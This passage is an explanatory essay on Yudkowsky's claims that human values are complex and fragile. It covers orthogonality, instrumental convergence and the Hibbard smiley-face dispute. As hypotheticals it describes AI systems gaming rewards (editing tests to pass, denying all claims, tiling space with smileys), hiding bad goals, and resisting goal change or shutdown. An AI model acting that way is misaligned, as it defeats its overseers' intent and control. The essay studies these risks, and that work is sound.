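# The Complexity and Fragility of Human Values

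## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Complexity of value is the claim that no short description can specify what human beings value. Fragility of value is the claim that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to outcomes that are nearly worthless by the right values. Both claims are mainly the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He uses them to argue that a very powerful AI with the wrong goals would leave a future with almost nothing in it that people care about, even if its makers meant well.

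The best-known statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, a blog essay of 29 January 2009. It argues that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals and "metamorals", the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. This still allows for a galaxy of beings who look nothing like humans and pursue pleasures that no human could understand, which the essay describes as the future if things go right.

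If the inheritance of human values fails, Yudkowsky expects a "dull" outcome, meaning one with little worth to us, though not necessarily one with cruelty or pain. A galaxy of paperclips would contain nobody to suffer or be bored, and nothing a human would have reason to be glad of. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* describes the likely result as perhaps "just a dull, boring loss". People could still die along the way. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attribute that danger to indifference rather than malice.

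*Value is Fragile* does not contain the full argument for its thesis. Yudkowsky says in it that the defence rests on about three quarters of his earlier posts, and that a summary would take more than a day's work. Testing the thesis therefore requires laying out the steps of the argument and defining the terms they use.

### The basic terms

An *optimiser* is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest by some measure. A phone's route planner is a modest example, since it compares ways of crossing town and returns the quickest. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes grading an optimiser's strength by the fraction of all possible outcomes that it ranks at least as high as the one it brought about. The smaller the fraction, the stronger the optimiser. If only one outcome in a million would have done as well, the system has exerted about 20 bits of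 optimisation, because halving the set of possible outcomes 20 times leaves roughly a millionth of it. The calculation ignores whether the ranking is any good, so a system can be a very strong optimiser for something worthless.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses the example of deciding whether to give a sick sister penicillin. The utility is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. An action's expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability given that action. If her chance of survival is 90 per cent with the drug and 30 per cent without it, the expected utility is 0.9 for giving penicillin and 0.3 for doing nothing. An ideal decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected utility.

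A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something the agent wants because it helps to get something else. Someone who wants chocolate picks up the car keys to drive to the shop. If the radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, they no longer want the keys but still want chocolate.

Real people's values are less orderly than a utility function implies. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that utility functions are problematic when an agent has several objectives that can't be reduced to one another. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of a shopper weighing sustainability against safety. It is unclear whether sustainability should count three times as much as safety or one and a half times, or whether the two can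 be added at all. Heylighen concludes that nobody could write down a complete utility function for real-world decisions. The argument about fragility does not need such a function. It requires only that people can tell a good future from a nearly worthless one, and if human values are hard to express as a formula, a programmer who tries to give a machine such a formula is even more likely to get it wrong.

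A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, as exam marks are for understanding. *Goodhart's law* says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or machines optimise for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. One of Heylighen's examples is measuring scientists' productivity by how many publications they produce. Once careers depend on that number, researchers publish more, and much of it is redundant or preliminary. In Yudkowsky's example, the proxy for happiness is smiles, and an AI that optimises for smiles fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

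### The orthogonality thesis

The *orthogonality thesis* is the standard answer to the natural objection that a machine clever enough to do that would also be clever enough to see that it was pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal (another term for a terminal value). A route planner finds the way to a casino as readily as to a hospital, and improving its planning would not make it favour hospitals.

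Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis leaves open whether a fully *rational* being would have to care about some things and not others. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner. The thesis is also compatible with objective moral facts, since a machine might lack whatever faculty lets people grasp those facts and still be extremely good at getting things done. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

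In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by supposing that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. They would do research, build factories, and keep themselves fed. A machine could do all of that reasoning without being paid, with paperclips themselves as its goal. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that some possible design would produce such an agent, from a strong form, that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient, or unable to look at itself clearly.

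Yudkowsky argues that the machine would not choose to change its goal either. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders. In the same way, a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips, would refuse to become kind because it can foresee that this would lead to fewer paperclips.

All of this concerns which minds are possible and implies very little about which minds anyone will build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be far from easy. But many people read the thesis more strongly because they take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses supporters of sliding from "possible" to "probable". Its author polled readers on what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 chose the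 answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers that were only about possibility. The samples are tiny, and the wording seems to have mattered a lot. The complaint is still fair, because software engineers overwhelmingly do not want to wipe out the world, and that alone could make the goals of actual AI systems very unlike a random draw from all possible goals.

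### The five premises

In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), complexity, fragility and orthogonality already appear as separate theses. To get all the way to a worthless future, the argument needs five premises:

1. Human values have no short description.
2. Strong optimisation for a version of those values with an important part missing destroys most of the value.
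3. Other minds do not acquire these values merely by being intelligent or successful.
4. A superintelligent AI would optimise hard and hold lasting control.
5. The AI systems people build would have values that are wrong in a damaging way.

The length of a "short description" here means the length of the shortest computer program that would capture human preferences, including the preferences people would keep after thinking them through. MIRI compares leaving out part of these preferences to misdialling a telephone number, since getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to somebody who is 90 per cent similar to your friend. The premise covers only some omissions. *Value is Fragile* grants that some single losses would not destroy all value, and claims only that more than one of them would.

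The premise about other minds makes a stronger claim than orthogonality because it includes the word "successful". One could accept that intelligence brings no particular values with it and still think that any mind which thrives in competition must have acquired something like curiosity. Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing terminal from instrumental values. A paperclip maximiser would study electromagnetism because the knowledge leads to more paperclips, without needing to value knowledge for its own sake. If that is right, competition rewards useful behaviour but does not determine a mind's terminal values.

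The last two premises turn the argument into a forecast. Muehlhauser and Helm state them conditionally, saying that the result could be disastrous if a self-improving AI became too powerful for humans to stop and if its goals differed from ours. The usual reason for expecting such an AI to take and keep control is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have the same reasons to stay in existence, gather resources and protect those goals from change. Bostrom notes exceptions (an agent might alter its own goals so that others could trust its promises), and the general claim is less well supported than its popularity suggests. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general formalisation of the idea that power is a convergent goal, or a formal argument for it.

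Many critics doubt Yudkowsky's premise about the systems people build, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains why. In the familiar stories, a machine receives a crude order, such as to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and carries it out literally. The critics see no reason to assume that a superintelligent system would need to get its goals in such a primitive way. The same paper sets out the opposing worry that bad goals may be hard to detect, because AI systems are hard to interpret and one with bad goals would have a motive to hide them. Heylighen goes further than most critics and holds that orthogonality does not apply to large language models, since they absorb human values along with human text. This objection seems to aim at the wrong premise, because if language models do share our values, that undermines the forecast about the systems people build but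 does not make a paperclip maximiser any less possible.

### How the premises come apart

A value can be simple and still be fragile. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains arrive together. It can leave the junction in four states. People rate the state in which both trains go straight at 0.9, the two states in which one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the state in which both turn, and crash, at 0. These preferences are simple, but if the AI's utility function matches them in three states and wrongly rates the crash 1.0, the AI will prefer the crash to every other state.

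If the AI picked a state at random, the result would be worth 0.5 to people on average. Cross and colleagues model growing power with a formula called the Boltzmann optimiser. If all states start out equally likely, the formula makes the probability of each state proportional to $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the AI's rating of the state and $k$ is the AI's power. At $k = 10$, a crash has a probability of 70 per cent and the expected value to people is about 0.26. At $k = 100$, the expected value is below 0.0001, although the mistake in the utility function is still the same size. Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation, such as "quantilizers", which choose from the top fraction of possible actions instead of always taking the best one.

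A value can also be complex without being fragile. Suppose people regard 400 of 1,000 possible outcomes as perfect, with no pattern to which ones, and rate the rest at various lower levels. Specifying the 400 takes more than 900 bits. Yet a theorem proved by Cross and colleagues implies that a mistaken utility function must misjudge at least 401 outcomes to be catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation, by any method, drives human value to its minimum. Any perfect outcome that the AI still rates correctly stays at the top of its scale, so the errors have to demote all 400 and promote one of the worst outcomes. If only one outcome were perfect, two errors would be enough. Smaller mistakes can still lead to worse outcomes.

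The fragility argument also applies to beings other than AIs. MIRI gives the example of an alien species that shares almost all human values but minds repetition much less, and spends most of its computing power replaying one peak experience. Humans might also fall far short of the best feasible future by themselves. The research organisation Forethought considers a case in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it does, achieves a tenth of the value it could have. Making survival certain would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent. On those numbers, most of the lost value is lost in futures where humanity survives.

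Conversely, someone can reject fragility and still expect AI to be a disaster. They may think that roughly human values would produce a fine future, but doubt that current methods can get even that close. In *AGI Ruin*, a later list of dangers on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky asks for any method of running a very powerful AI that gives a significant chance that anyone survives. He does not ask for an AI that holds exact human values.

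Complexity adds a reason to expect mistakes. Yudkowsky observes in *Complexity of value* that orthogonality would be much less worrying if the right goal were about as easy to encode as the goal of making diamonds, because building a nice AI might then not be especially hard. The longer the description of the right goal has to be, the more places there are to get it wrong, whether programmers write it by hand or a machine learns it from examples.

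## Why human values may have no short description

Mathematicians measure the length of the shortest description of something by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. For a string of symbols $x$ and a programming language $U$, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$. The first million digits of pi look random, but a program of a few lines can print them, so their complexity is low. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language will run in another if you put an interpreter in front of it.

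No algorithm can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Although finding a short program for something proves that it is simple, failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complex. A strict proof that human values are complex is therefore probably out of reach, and the case has to rest on indirect evidence.

Applied to values, the measure concerns a program that takes a description of an outcome and returns the verdict people would give. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky uses a more practical standard. He counts value as complex if nobody can reliably find a simple goal that would make an AI achieve enough of the possible value, such as 90 per cent or even 20 per cent. A short program that only roughly matched human judgments would therefore refute him if its results were good enough.

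Yudkowsky also excludes what he calls "meta" solutions from the complexity of value thesis, which concerns goals that a programmer writes in directly, with no further reference to human beings. "Find out what people want and do that" is a short instruction, but the detail then comes from the people the AI studies. He favours this indirect route, and *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends detailed learning from human values as a starting point.

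The claim that human values have no short description should also exclude methods that nobody could use or would be willing to use. Yudkowsky allows that a very small machine, with perhaps 100 internal states, might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it reached one like ours. By the strict definition, such a machine would show that human values are simple, but it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and destroy vast numbers of thinking beings.

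Yudkowsky's general reason for expecting no short formula is that most strings don't compress. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes and fewer than $2^{7921}$ programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in $2^{79}$ has a program that short. (Yudkowsky's own figure, fewer than 1 in 1,024, is roughly right for a saving of ten bits and understates his case for ten bytes.) But this applies to strings picked at random, and the movements of the planets, for example, follow from a short law. The count is therefore little evidence about values unless there is some reason to think that values are more like random strings than like those movements.

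### Many goods without a common core

One reason human values may have no short description is that people want many different things. Yudkowsky cites a list by the American philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness in who gets what, freedom, achievement, peace, adventure and a good reputation.

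People often suggest that one of these goods is only a means to another, for example that we want freedom only because it makes us happy. Yudkowsky tests such claims by looking for some third thing that would produce the happiness better. An agent with little power might well give people more freedom to make them happier. A very powerful agent that cared only about happiness could keep an enormous number of brains at maximum happiness with no freedom at all. Anyone who thinks that world has lost something wants freedom for more than the happiness it brings. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes in the wiki article on the subject that the desire to survive accounts for a great many human choices but not all of them.

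A list of 30 goods, each with a one-line definition and a number for its relative importance, would fit on a page, so most of the complexity must come from the definitions. Yudkowsky imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a simulated world. The person objects that friendships ought to be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. The AI could not have worked out the next answer from anything the person had said earlier.

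He compares this to writing a rule by hand to recognise pictures of cats, which he calls impossible. Trained neural networks now recognise cats easily, using a very large set of learned numbers. Their success shows that a machine can acquire a complicated concept, but it is no evidence that the concept has a short definition.

Human values may not be special in this respect. Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even the goal of maximising paperclips is badly underspecified. It leaves open whether staples count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap at first use. If a paperclip must have some chance of clipping paper, the maximiser has a reason to leave some paper and perhaps some people around, which makes it much less threatening. Petersen is right that ordinary concepts raise many such questions, but this makes building a good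 AI harder, because every item on Frankena's list raises questions of the same kind and many of the possible answers are bad.

Yudkowsky thinks accurate belief differs from values because it has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection favored abilities that helped our ancestors find fruit, recognize poisonous snakes and work out who was plotting against them, and those abilities were later good enough to discover general relativity. If values have no such core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may fail on a fourth that is unlike the others. Yudkowsky would be suspicious of an AI that seemed to produce correct moral answers without any identifiable source, because it might have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

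Some philosophers think that ethics has a core. Petersen describes a tradition, running from Immanuel Kant to Christine Korsgaard, which holds that any agent that seeks a consistent policy for acting is thereby ethical. If that were right, a fairly short account of consistency might guide values as the rules of evidence guide belief. The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied, plausibly, that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be entirely consistent.

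### One selection pressure and many drives

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains how a process with a single criterion could produce complicated values. Natural selection favours genes by their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies that reach later generations, including copies carried by relatives. Nobody had this concept before the twentieth century, and hardly anybody wants fitness for its own sake. People want other things, such as chocolate, and they use contraception even though it limits how many children they have.

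A mind that cared only about fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would give up sweets as soon as they did harm. Evolution didn't produce such minds because early animals could not work out how a meal in autumn would affect a birth the following summer. Instead, it produced brains that found many separate things rewarding, such as sugar, fat, nest-building, driving off rivals and helping siblings. Yudkowsky describes this as one goal that "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When our ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. Rebuilding the brain around fitness would have been a far bigger change, and evolution can't redesign a brain the way an engineer rewrites a program.

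*Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a hypothetical offer to test whether fitness is what we want: you die now, and something else uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as those atoms could. Almost nobody would consider this the best offer they had ever had, though a fitness maximizer would.

This partly answers the worry about coin tosses and orbits. Evolution added rewards one at a time, for reasons that depended on accidents in our ancestors' lives, so there is no reason to expect one short rule to generate them all. But this account doesn't establish how many bits it takes to describe the resulting values, and it may overstate how much of their variety is genetic.

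Supporters of "shard theory", among them the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, think that fairly simple inborn drives plus learning produce most of what adults value. Babies blink by reflex, but they are not born with a fear of death in the abstract, and no baby wants banknotes. The genome can't easily attach a reward to such things, because the brain has no concept of them until it learns one. If this is right, the inborn part of human values might have quite a short description. Adult values could still be very complex, because a learner also takes in information from its surroundings:

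$$K(\text{adult values}) \lesssim K(\text{drives and learning rule}) + K(\text{experience})$$

A lifetime's experience contains a huge amount of information, so this limit is very loose. A programmer who copied only the drives into a machine could expect it to develop human-like values only if it also learned as humans do, from something like a human upbringing. That would help anyone who hopes to have a machine learn values instead of writing them down, but it would not provide a short statement of the goal.

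We can't infer much about the complexity of human values from the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds at most two bits and the whole genome at most about 775 megabytes. DNA can't pass on more information than that about what to want. The true amount must be far smaller, since the same DNA has to build kidneys and bones, and it could be tiny. But adults' values could exceed the limit, since much of what they value may come from experience. The brain gives a more relevant limit. *Value is complex and fragile* argues that with a complete map of your brain, an AI could in principle compute your judgment of any finite set of outcomes. Human values therefore can't be infinitely complex, but they could still be far too complex to write down.

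### The mother in the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with a story. Your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you use a wheelchair and can't go in after her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device with no intelligence that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Yudkowsky had thought of something similar for an unfinished science-fiction story, which he recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* as what finally broke his habit of starting from the human mind when he imagined other minds.

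The user can set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If the chance is 99 per cent after heads and 1 per cent after tails, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1. The device in effect multiplies the ordinary probability of each outcome by the chance that it won't trigger a reset.

The device doesn't understand English, so you hold up a photograph of your mother and set it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the air. Explosions are rare, but a strong enough preference for distance makes up for that. Suppose a firefighter had a 1 in 10 chance of carrying her 30 metres, and an explosion had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of throwing her 100 metres. If an outcome has a 1 in 1,000,000,000 chance of escaping a reset when she ends up 30 metres away, and a 1 in 100 chance when she ends up 100 metres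 away, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue.

If you forbid explosions, she may fall from an upper window and break her neck. If you require that she survive, she may come out with terrible burns. If you require good health, something may terrify her on the way out, such as the giant purple monster Yudkowsky suggests. A wormhole to a desert island would leave her alive and well but cut off from everyone she knows. Saving her could also harm others. Most people would accept the death of the family dog to save her life, though they would rather avoid it. It is less clear whether they would accept the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, or whether their answer would change if she had only eighteen months to live.

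Each new condition blocks one route to a bad result and leaves the others open. Human rescuers don't need the conditions. People foresee that blowing up a building with their mother inside would kill her, and they don't want that, so the plan never comes up, even though their brains store no rule against it. Writing the wish out in full would mean recording a verdict on every possible course of events, like programming a computer to play chess by storing a move for every position. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

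That claim is too strong for modest requests. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that an AI for making cheeseburgers could have a goal that penalises anything consequential crossing a boundary around the AI, except the cheeseburger. Such a goal might be short enough to write by hand. Someone would still have to define "consequential", but that looks easier than writing down the whole of morality. Dai also observed that failing to think of a simple goal is weak evidence that none exists, because an enormous number of goals are simple enough to write by hand.

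Smaller versions of the burning building problem may already occur in ordinary software. *AIs as Modern Genies* describes a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and might edit the tests instead, and an AI agent handling insurance claims that might clear its backlog by denying them all. The article proposes a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant.

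Some readers had taken the story as a prediction that AI would be unable to understand human wishes, and thought that language models had proved it wrong. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the story, answering that the device in it isn't an AI and that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments well. His point was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences, as opposed to its knowledge. In a longer comment, he put that amount at more than a hundred bits and less than a billion, and used 13,333 as a placeholder. He left open how hard it would be to supply those bits, and the story doesn't rule out people doing it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

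The range is a guess, and the genome doesn't confirm it, since 6.2 billion bits is above its upper end. The critics who replied made a more serious objection, that language models trained to follow instructions both know what people want and mostly do it, with lapses such as writing a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme. The mathematics gives this reply some support. Kolmogorov complexity can also be measured relative to information a machine already has, and for a machine with a good model of human wishes, a few words may be enough to specify a very complicated goal. Yudkowsky's distinction still stands, because a system can understand a request without wanting what the request describes. But if the machine already has the information, the length of a full description is no longer a good guide to how hard the remaining work is.

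### Whether one good could be enough

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the best-known attempt to put all of value in one sentence. It holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test it with a "Golem Genie", an imaginary being that enforces whatever moral theory you give it, literally and throughout the universe, until the end of time. Given hedonism, the genie would use all available matter to make copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. Philosophers call such matter hedonium. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of this result as evidence that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

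They get similar results from other short theories. A genie that minimised suffering would painlessly kill everyone. A genie that satisfied as many desires as possible might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. They admit that they can't test every moral theory.

A committed hedonist can accept the genie's universe and explain away our dislike of it. Evolution gave us a taste for variety because it helped our ancestors, and that taste may be no guide to what is good. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad apply such arguments to AI and favour a "parliamentary" approach, named after the idea of giving rival moral theories seats in an imaginary parliament. But evolution also gave us pleasure, and for the same sort of reason, so the hedonist has to explain why the argument discredits everything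 else we value but not pleasure.

Hedonism is also much shorter in English than it would be in a program. Petersen quotes Aristotle's remark that "to say that happiness is the chief good seems a platitude". Muehlhauser and Helm report an emerging view in neuroscience that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine that defined pleasure this way could add the gloss to the experience of lying still. If the definition covered any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest number it could hold. A hedonist must also decide whether two identical minds count twice, whether to maximise total or average pleasure, and how to compare universes that contain infinitely many people.

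Dai accepted that utilitarians had made little progress on such questions, but thought this might be because they had never had much reason to be so precise. A complete version of hedonism could be long and still be far shorter than a list of everything humans want.

### Values that people would keep on reflection

Muehlhauser and Helm also cite a psychology experiment in which researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly swapped it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had picked a solemn face. The experiment is good evidence that people don't know their own preferences, but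 weak evidence that those preferences are complex, since a person could be just as wrong about a simple one.

Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence from brain research bears more directly on complexity. The brain appears to use at least two systems for assigning value, one based on habit and another on planning, and it often judges things relative to a shifting reference point, such as what a person already owns. This evidence describes how people choose now, but they add that the values people would hold if they knew more, and had the desires they wished to have, "might be simpler and easier to specify". For example, someone who could choose their own tastes might stop wanting to eat ice cream regularly.

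*Thou Art Godshatter* explains why human motives are complicated, but Dai objected that this doesn't establish that human values are complicated too. People might come to regard most of their motives as mere behaviour, just as somebody with Tourette's syndrome who swears at random does not thereby value swearing. The complexity thesis therefore needs a further premise about how much of this complexity people would keep on reflection.

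When other LessWrong readers asked whether he would discard boredom, or sympathy for other conscious beings, Dai said that he might. The only reason he could find for disliking an easy future was that he wanted to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, and that did not seem a good basis for his real preferences. Another reader thought that Dai had the burden of proof backwards, because brains hold a great deal of information and very few possible sets of values are simple. On this view, expecting a short rule to capture a brain's values is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner in a neat grid.

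The comparison with air works only if people reflecting on their values have no preference between simple and complicated results, and many people do have one. Philosophers, for example, often prefer a theory because it is simple. A short procedure for reflection can't add much complexity to the values it starts from unless it brings in new information, but it can remove a great deal. Different people may also reach different results. Someone who begins by guarding against oversimplifying their values will probably keep more of them than someone who begins by looking for a single principle, so there may be no single answer to how complex "human values" would be after reflection.

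Whether human values have a short description may not matter much for the design of AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page argued that the important thing is whether people are confident enough in some exact statement of their goal to commit to it irrevocably. They plainly are not, and the commenter thought they wouldn't be even if everybody were certain that they wanted only diamonds. Yudkowsky replied that complexity also affects small tasks. If it takes a long specification to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars, the problem arises long before anyone has to decide on humanity's ultimate goal.

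### Complex values and simple outcomes

Dai also argued that even if human values are as complex as Yudkowsky believes, acting on them could lead to a simple outcome. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, a desire to fill the universe with matter in a state of bliss, which it cares about far more than anything else. While the alien can't fulfill this desire, it behaves almost exactly like a human. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very uniform, although those values are at least as complex as ours.

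Humans could be in a similar position without knowing it. Most of our desires seem to need only limited resources. A person can enjoy only so many meals and keep up with only so many friends, and a second galaxy would not add much to either. If only a few human values can keep using more resources, those few would shape most of a very large future. Dai suggested that people might then get nearly everything they want from an AI that had only those values, and whose goal might be short enough to write by hand. They would have to weigh the loss from leaving out their other values against the risk of mistakes in trying to copy all of them.

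The size of the loss depends on how values combine. Suppose that friendship can contribute at most 100 units of value however large the universe is, while pleasure can contribute a billion. If the two add, an AI that ignored friendship would lose one ten-millionth of the total. If they multiply, a future without friendship is worth nothing. Dai acknowledged that his shortcut assumes addition, and that an AI would also need any value that multiplies the others, even one that uses hardly any resources.

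## The smiley-face example and the dispute over it

Even if nobody can write human values down in full, a machine might learn them from examples. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed an early scheme of this kind, and Yudkowsky's smiley-face example began as an objection to it. They argued about it by email in 2003 and again in 2006, and others have continued the argument since.

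### From happy faces to molecular smileys

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected rules of conduct such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because laws are always ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted instead to give machines emotions, above all unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result of this learning into much more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not. In this kind of training, called *reinforcement learning*, a system comes to favour whatever behaviour earns a reward.

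Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model for the machine was a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where they need it.

The dispute began over politics when Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, attacked the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). The guidelines used words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them, and Hibbard expected rich organisations to define them to suit themselves. He wanted government regulation, and Yudkowsky challenged him to name one regulation specific enough to enforce. Hibbard's draft regulation of 29 May 2003 covered any learning machine above a speed he guessed at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Such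 a machine would have to start with "human happiness" as its only source of reinforcement, and an algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would detect that happiness from faces, voices and body language.

Yudkowsky replied within two hours that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy this rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The scheme would appear to work until the AI could replace people with mannequins, or for as long as it calculated that it would lose the fight.

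Hibbard replied the next morning that a machine that only pursued immediate rewards would not be intelligent. He argued that an intelligent one would build a model of the world in which human happiness was linked to a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and worthwhile work. He gave himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple reward for him, but he never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

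This is less reassuring than it looks. Hibbard loved his wife, so he didn't want a doll, and her voice mattered to him only as a sign of how she was. Someone whose only terminal value was the sound would not object to the tape. By Hibbard's own account, an intelligent machine uses its model of the world to predict what will bring reward. A better model would predict that mannequins bring it too.

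His remarks about babies are harder to dismiss. Babies start with simple rewards, such as warmth, milk and smiles, and grow up to love their mothers, so a learner can end up caring about more than the signals that trained it. Supporters of shard theory now hold a similar view of adult values in general. Neither man could settle by email whether a machine would develop in the same way, and towards the values its makers hoped for.

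The smiley-face example appeared three years later, in a draft of Yudkowsky (2008), an introduction to AI risk published as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. He also asked whether a superintelligence hard-wired with that network would tile the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. He called this a technical failure, meaning that the code runs as written but doesn't do what the programmer thinks it does.

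Hibbard made three complaints in his message of 5 June 2006. First, Yudkowsky had gone straight from Hibbard's proposal to a story about a failed army neural network, although Hibbard had never said he would use that kind of network. Second, Hibbard argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any living person, which would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. Third, he had changed the proposal in 2004 so that the machine never stops learning what happiness is. In the new version, one set of processes learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Another set learns how to act, and is reinforced by happiness as the recognisers define it at the time.

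Yudkowsky explained the next day that he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote real people, and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal, while others had only mentioned it in conversation or on email lists. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to any rebuttal, but he saw no relevant difference between the old proposal and the new one.

### How a rule can fit every example and still go wrong

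Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of the mechanism in a blog essay, *Magical Categories* (2008). In the essay's example, programmers show a learning system pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The system searches for a rule that labels each picture correctly.

A great many rules can fit the programmers' labels. Suppose a picture consists of 10 squares, each black or white. There are 1,024 possible pictures, and a rule assigns yes or no to each, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules. If the programmers label 100 different pictures, $2^{924}$ rules match all the labels. For any other picture, exactly half of those rules give yes and half give no. Yudkowsky uses black-and-white images 256 squares on a side, for which there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible rules.

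The examples alone therefore can't determine which rule the system learns. That also depends on the system's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favour some rules over others. "A smiling human face" and "two eyes above an upturned curve" might both fit all the programmers' examples, and the programmers may have no way to tell which rule the system has learned.

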